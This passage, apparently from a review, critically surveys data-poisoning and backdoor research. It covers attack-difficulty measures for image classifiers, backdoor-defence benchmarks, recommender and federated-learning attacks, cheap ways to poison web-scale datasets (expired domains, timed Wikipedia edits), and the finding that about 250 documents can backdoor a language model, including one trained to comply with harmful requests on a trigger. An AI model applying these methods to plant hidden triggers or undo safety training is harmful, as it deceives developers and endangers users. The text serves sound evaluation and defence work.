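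To test the measure more widely, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes and ran 72,000 attacks. For planes, gradient matching succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA images and 94% on the low-EPA ones. Some of this gap may come from images that the clean model already mislabelled as the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues excluded such cases from a later analysis but don't mention doing so here.

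A second experiment avoids this problem by using only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. Its models were fine-tuned from a pretrained network. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the high-EPA images and 95% of the low-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 1% of the high-EPA images and 28% of the low-EPA ones.

The model's confidence at the end of training was not an adequate substitute for EPA. In one comparison, two groups of images both had average confidence above 99.8%, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the high-EPA group and 91% of the time on the lower-EPA group.

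EPA requires the correct label, which an operator may not have for new images. The dominant prediction score (DPS) instead uses the share of predictions that went to the most frequent label. That label was correct for 99.6% of the 2,000 images with the highest scores, but an image that the model consistently mislabels also gets a high score.

### Distance and budget for a chosen label

EPA and DPS give one number per image, but the same image may be easier to get misclassified as a bird than as a truck. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that also depend on the label the attacker wants.

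The poisoning distance δ measures how far the clean model's parameters w have to move before the model gives image x the attacker's label y:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters w − ηg labels x as y

Here g is the gradient of the loss on x with label y, so the parameters move in the direction that most quickly makes y more likely. A program finds δ by trying larger and smaller steps. The search needs only a trained model and took 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels of an image.

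The second measure, τ, estimates how much poison an attacker would need to reach the altered parameters that this step produces. Training can settle at those parameters only if the pull of the poison cancels the pull of the clean data, so the attacker needs more poison when the clean data pull more strongly away from them. An existing theorem gives a minimum share of poisoned data from this condition. τ is not a certificate, because the minimum applies only to one set of altered parameters, and a different set might mislabel the same image with less poison.

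Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong label for each of the ten classes. In eight classes, δ was smaller for the easiest label, as expected. For ships, the average δ was 0.085 for the easiest label, where attacks succeeded 93% of the time, and 0.119 for the hardest, where they succeeded 67%. The τ values were also in the expected order in eight classes, but both measures failed for horses.

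### How reliable the predictions are

Comparing the highest and lowest EPA scores makes EPA look more precise than it is for ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen images of planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.14, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51, so EPA accounted for about 26%.

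The measure also failed on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA ones, the reverse of the prediction. Xu and colleagues think the cause was underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

On CIFAR-10, differences between target images could matter more than large differences in poisoning budget. In one experiment, gradient matching succeeded 70% of the time on easy targets with a budget of 0.1%, and 73% of the time on hard targets with a budget of 5%. A claim that a model tolerates a certain share of poison may therefore be true for some images and badly wrong for others.

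These measures could help a tester who can run only a few designed attacks choose which images to target. But Xu and colleagues checked them against only three attacks, and other images might be easy targets for an attack that works differently. A sensible test would include both low-EPA images and random ones.

### Defences outside their original settings

Tests of defences also cover a narrow range of conditions. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defences were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Most of the attacks used visible triggers and changed the labels of the poisoned images. The most common poisoning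 rates were 1% and 5%.

About 58% of the papers considered a defence-aware attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These figures don't show how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences.

Abad and colleagues then tested about 15 defences themselves, using five attacks, four networks and three datasets. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to suppress the attacker's, had about 99% accuracy and an attack success rate below 10% on MNIST, but it didn't finish within the time limit on ImageNet-1K. Only Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the training data, worked well on ImageNet-1K, with accuracy between about 66% and 80% and an attack success rate of 1% or less. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Metasift reduced accuracy to about 12%.

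The ranking of the defences also changed with the amount of poison. The table gives average attack success rates on CIFAR-100. NAD retrains the poisoned model, guided by a cleaned copy. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to a part of the network, then replaces that part.

| Defence | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8% | 23% | 48% | 68% | 9–13% |
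| Trap and Replace | 27% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 48–55% |
| NAD | 32% | 33% | 21% | 25% | 62–65% |
| Spectral signatures | 41% | 64% | 80% | 95% | 47–58% |

Metasift has the lowest attack success rate at 0.5% poison, but the resulting model is right about one time in eight, so it is of little use. At 20% poison, Metasift falls to third place. These averages also combine attacks of very different strength. Including an attack that rarely works even without a defence makes every defence look better, so readers also need the undefended success rate for each attack.

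A defence that works against sophisticated attacks may still fail against simple ones. BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, still had a 94% success rate on CIFAR-100 against compatibility clustering, a defence that filters the training data. Testing a defence against a sophisticated attack is therefore no substitute for testing it against generic ones.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several look worse than they would with tuning. Their results are therefore better evidence that the published figures don't carry over to new settings than that the defences can't work there. Chance also affected the results. When they repeated one BadNets test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, though accuracy on clean images was mostly stable.

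### Recommenders under one protocol

*RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) is a software library for running different attacks, detectors and recommenders on the same data. Testers can also set how much of the data the attacker can see. Cheng and colleagues released a library in 2024 that covers both predicted ratings and recommendation lists, using either ratings or records of what people clicked or bought.

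In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, on Yelp data, the promoted items had a top-ten hit ratio of 1.14% without an attack. Four generic attacks (random, average, bandwagon and segment) lowered it to between 0.53% and 0.78%, even though the attacker could see all the data. RevAdv, an optimised attack, raised it to 1.87% with access to only 20% of the data. The differences are small and are reported without margins of error, but an operator who had tried only the generic attacks would have concluded that fake accounts couldn't promote items.

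The detectors' results also depended on the attack. A detector called FAP, which traces suspicion through the links between users and items, caught 97% of the fake accounts in a segment attack but only 18% of those made by RevAdv. In the segment test, it also flagged about a third of the genuine users. Filtering with another detector, based on principal components, made the "average" attack more effective by raising its hit ratio.

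The table uses Cheng and colleagues' results to compare recommenders by the share of users whose top-50 list contained a promoted item. MF is matrix factorisation, and CiaoDVD is a set of film ratings from a shopping site. AUSH trains a neural network on data about genuine users to produce realistic fake accounts, without using any knowledge of the recommender.

| Data and attack | MF | NeuMF | LightGCN | SGL |
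|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 0.1% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0% |
| MovieLens 100K, bandwagon | 0.2% | 6.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| MovieLens 100K, AUSH | 54.3% | 43.0% | 51.0% | 5.4% |
| MovieLens 100K, RevAdv | 43.3% | 38.4% | 30.8% | 32.8% |
| CiaoDVD, random | 5.2% | 98.9% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| CiaoDVD, bandwagon | 3.0% | 97.8% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| CiaoDVD, AUSH | 18.6% | 98.9% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| CiaoDVD, RevAdv | 11.3% | 73.8% | 69.1% | 41.3% |

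On MovieLens 100K, matrix factorisation looks almost immune to the random and bandwagon attacks but is the most vulnerable of the four recommenders to both AUSH and RevAdv. Like the random and bandwagon attacks, AUSH uses no knowledge of the recommender's algorithm, so the order of the systems by robustness can differ even between two attacks of this kind.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that SGL is the more robust design and suggest that its extra training task filters out abnormal data. The first three attacks support the conclusion on both datasets, but RevAdv doesn't. On CiaoDVD, it reached 41% of SGL's users, compared with 11% for matrix factorisation.

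The generic ranking was sometimes right. On CiaoDVD, for example, NeuMF was the most exposed recommender under all four attacks. The attacks also used many fake accounts, equal to 20% of the genuine users, so the ranking might be different at the 1% or 5% common in other experiments.

The length of the recommendation list can matter as much as the attack. For NeuMF on CiaoDVD, the random attack had a hit ratio of zero in top-ten lists and the bandwagon attack had a hit ratio of 96%, although the two attacks look almost equal in the table.

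### What a test report should state

A report that a system "withstood eight attacks" says little about algorithm-specific attacks unless it also explains how those attacks relate to the system. A reader would need to know:

- the learning algorithm and its training settings, including the network, the optimiser, the size of the dataset and any pretraining;
- which parts of that algorithm each attack's design uses, and whether the testers recomputed the poison for this system or reused poison made for another;
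- what the attacker knew about the data, the model and any defence;
- the budget, both as a number of examples and as a share of the data;
- the attacker's success rate with no poison, and each attack's success rate with no defence;
- how the testers chose the targets, and how much success varied between them;
- how many starting points and training runs they used, with margins of error.

The success rate with no defence shows whether an attack works. If feature collision succeeds 4% of the time on an undefended network and 3% of the time on a defended one, the test provides almost no evidence about the defence. Readers also need the training settings and the origin of the poison to tell whether an attack was designed for the system being tested or for a different one.

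The results should also list each attack separately, with the same budget and measure of harm for all of them. A comparison of two algorithms should include an attack designed for each.

An informative summary for an image classifier might read as follows, with invented figures: "We trained ResNet-18 from scratch on 50,000 images, and the attacker could alter 500 of them. The best generic attack succeeded on 2% of 200 random targets. Gradient matching, recomputed for our training procedure from eight starting points, succeeded on 31% of the same targets and on 88% of the 20 with the lowest EPA." A reader would learn that the generic result was a poor guide to the gradient matching result for this classifier, and that some images were far more vulnerable than average.

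## Evidence from deployed systems and large training runs

In a benchmark, the testers choose the data, the budget and the training procedure. A real attacker has to target whatever system a company runs, usually without seeing it. Companies rarely disclose attacks on their recommender systems, so outsiders don't know how often real attacks succeed or how closely they resemble the standard benchmark attacks.

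Researchers have filled part of this gap by attacking live services, simulating realistic conditions and estimating the cost of planting poisoned data. These studies can show that an attack is feasible and roughly what it costs but, like laboratory tests, they can't rule out a stronger attack.

### Fake visits on live websites

Many websites show a list of items under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build this list by counting co-visits, in which a person visits two items in the same session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked such lists on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

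They assumed that the sites score the similarity of items i and j as

s(i, j) = w(i, j) / f(w(i), w(j))

where w(i, j) is the number of co-visits, w(i) is the total number of visits to item i, and f corrects for popularity. In a published description of YouTube's system, f multiplies the two totals. The site lists the items with the highest scores, though YouTube leaves out videos with very few views.

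The attacker's script visits the promoted item and another item, called the anchor, one after the other until the promoted item enters the anchor's list. The correction for popularity makes little-known items easy to promote. Suppose the last video on an anchor's list has 2,000 views and 200 co-visits with the anchor. A promoted video with 100 views and no co-visits overtakes it after m fake co-visits if

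m / (100 + m) > 200 / 2,000

The anchor's own views cancel out, and 12 fake co-visits are enough. If the promoted video already had 10,000 views, the attacker would need 1,112. The attacker calculates this number for every possible anchor, then chooses the set of anchors that should expose the promoted item to the most visitors within the budget.

This attack is algorithm-specific because the cost and the choice of anchors come from the recommender's scoring rule. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) also describes it as optimised for one type of recommender, unlike the earlier shilling attacks. The random and average attacks consist of fake ratings, which this type of recommender doesn't use. They couldn't have revealed the weakness, so a site could withstand both and still be easy to manipulate.

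Yang, Gong and Cai chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each site. To demote an item, they promoted the ones ranked just below it until the item dropped off the list. They spent about a week estimating quantities they couldn't see, such as view counts, and then attacked for three weeks. They used a single computer and a service that disguised its location, costing about $10 a month.

On YouTube, Yang, Gong and Cai made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours. By the end, the attack had succeeded on more than half of the anchors they selected, and each promoted video appeared on average in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos. Those other videos had over 600,000 past views in total, but this figure doesn't measure how many people saw the promoted video. Promoted restaurants on Yelp entered more than 20 lists on average, and promoted LinkedIn profiles about 15.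 The attack succeeded on a smaller share of anchors on eBay, which they attribute to eBay hiding its view counts. Amazon replaced the list with a different one once a product had sold more than about five times, so their Amazon results cover only products that kept the original list.

They compared the designed attack with simpler ones only in a simulation with 100,000 items, where it did substantially better than choosing the most popular anchors or random ones. On the live sites they ran only the designed attack, so a simpler one might have worked too. Recommendation lists also change on their own, and the results don't include untouched items for comparison.

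The experiments affected what real people saw, and the owners of demoted items may have lost some visitors. Yang, Gong and Cai kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies, and confirmed that the study was exempt from review by an ethics board. To test YouTube's personal recommendations, they used 25 accounts of their own as victims. These precautions mean the study can't show how much harm a large attack would do.

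The results may not apply to the same sites today. By 2017, Google had described a more complex YouTube recommender based on deep learning, and Yang, Gong and Cai didn't know whether their attack would work on it. Sites can also withhold information that the attacker needs. In the simulation, showing view counts only as ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

### Federated learning with fewer attackers

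The attacks on robust averaging in federated learning usually assumed that the attacker controls a large share of the devices. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that this is unrealistic for systems that run on people's phones. They changed several assumptions:

| Assumption | Earlier research | Shejwalkar and colleagues, for phones |
|---|---|---|
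| Total number of devices | 50–100 | Thousands to billions |
| Devices used in each round of training | All | A small fraction |
| Share of devices with poisoned data | 20–50% | At most 0.1% |
| Share of devices sending false updates | 20–50% | At most 0.01% |

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations. An attacker who wanted to control 25% of them would need 250 million phones. Even 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate. The attacker would also have to alter the software on every phone and avoid detection.

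With these smaller shares, the attacks did much less damage, even when the server simply averaged all the updates. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models. Purchase is a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 classes.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | False updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

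The paper gives conflicting figures for how much false updates reduced accuracy on a third dataset, of handwritten characters. One figure is ten percentage points and the other is about two.

Norm-bounding, a simple defence that shrinks any update above a fixed size before averaging, reduced the losses to one percentage point or less on all three datasets. Two more complicated rules, including the trimmed mean, did about as well.

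Shejwalkar and colleagues designed false updates to increase the model's error, then scaled them to do as much harm as the server's averaging rule would let through. Because the attack budget was so small, both these strong attacks and simply giving the training data wrong labels did almost no harm, so a generic test would have led to the same conclusion.

Much of the protection under plain averaging comes from the server's random choice of devices. In the handwriting experiment, it picked 50 of 34,000 devices in each round. If 0.01% of devices send false updates, a round has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so this happens in only two or three of 500 rounds. Real systems can use up to 5,000 devices per round, however, and the chance is then

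1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A single false update can ruin the model if its size is not limited. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that false updates did more harm under plain averaging when more devices took part in each round. They measured harm by the highest accuracy the model reached during training, which ignores any later damage. Their favourable result for plain averaging may therefore not hold in a system with large rounds. The result for norm-bounding is more reliable, because the number of devices per round did not noticeably affect it.

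These were simulations on public datasets, and they assumed the company could prevent mass registration of fake devices. They also covered only attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, so a company that wanted to rule out backdoors would need different tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label changes can plant a backdoor even in a system with advanced defences.

### Planting poison in datasets from the web

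*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two inexpensive ways to get poisoned data into training datasets collected from the web.

The first attack exploits how publishers distribute large image datasets. To avoid storing and sharing the images, they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains have since expired. Anyone can buy one and replace its images, and people who download the dataset later will get the replacements. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

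Researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets to see whether people still downloaded the datasets, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images from these domains, so they didn't poison anyone's data.

The researchers tested the attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it to match images with text. They couldn't change the captions, so they selected images whose existing captions suited the attack. The poison made the model give a chosen image the wrong label in 60% of cases. In a second test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

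The second method exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use as training data. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the snapshot stays in it permanently. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually estimate when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. They made no edits themselves, but used past edits and the time volunteers took to reverse them to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. The share would probably be lower in practice, because Wikipedia can limit or block people who make many edits.

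Neither method depends on how the model learns. An attacker can use either one to deliver poison made from a fixed recipe or computed for a particular algorithm, so the low cost applies to both kinds of attack. But the attacker doesn't control the rest of the training, and may not know which model will use the data, how its developer will filter it, or whether anyone will use it.

Defences at this stage can also work without knowledge of the poison's design. A dataset's publisher can include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image changes. The user's software then discards every image that doesn't match its code. This blocks replaced images however the attacker designed them, but it also removes images that a website has only resized or compressed. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original codes.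 Six of the datasets now include hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release until volunteers have had time to reverse bad edits.

### The search for past attacks

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset, by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about three million images, they found one match among the domains with more than ten images. It belonged to a domain speculator who had replaced every image with an advertisement. They found no match in LAION-400M.

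This is some evidence that the method wasn't in wide use by August 2022, the date of their last download. The evidence is weaker for LAION-400M, because they examined only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that had at least one changed image. The search also couldn't detect an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, or one who had owned the domain from the start.

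Even a complete search that found no poisoning wouldn't show that the datasets were hard to poison, since Carlini and colleagues had just shown that poisoning them was cheap. Attackers may have had no use for poisoning, or had easier ways to reach the same goal. Known incidents also give a biased picture of attackers' methods, since crude attacks are probably easier to notice than those designed to stay hidden.

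### How many documents a language model needs

Developers train language models on so much text that even a small percentage of it is more than most attackers could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. They also trained extra versions of the two smaller models on more or less text, and repeated every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

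The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

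The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. An earlier experiment poisoned 0.1% of the data, which here would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Their 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the data. A developer who assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data could therefore badly underestimate the danger to a large model.

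The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning tests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that trained it to comply when a request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

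Both attacks are generic. The gibberish attack follows an existing recipe, and Souly and colleagues didn't adjust it to the model's architecture or training procedure. Poison designed for the training procedure might need fewer than 250 documents, and the failure with 100 documents applies only to this recipe. Souly and colleagues mention another 2025 attack that uses gradients to compute its poison and makes a model learn a response to a prompt that never appears in the training data. The language model certificates that Ghitu and Wicker tested don't settle the question either, because they cover only fine-tuning data.

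However, the behaviour in the main experiment was very simple, and a model might need many more examples to learn something complicated, such as writing insecure code only for one company. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

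A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and a filter that removes unreadable text might catch them. If 6.5% of malicious Wikipedia edits reached a snapshot, planting 250 passages would take about 3,850 edits, and Wikipedia's volunteers would probably notice so much gibberish. Less conspicuous poison may be harder to remove. In February 2026, researchers reported a poison that survived 11 data-level defences.
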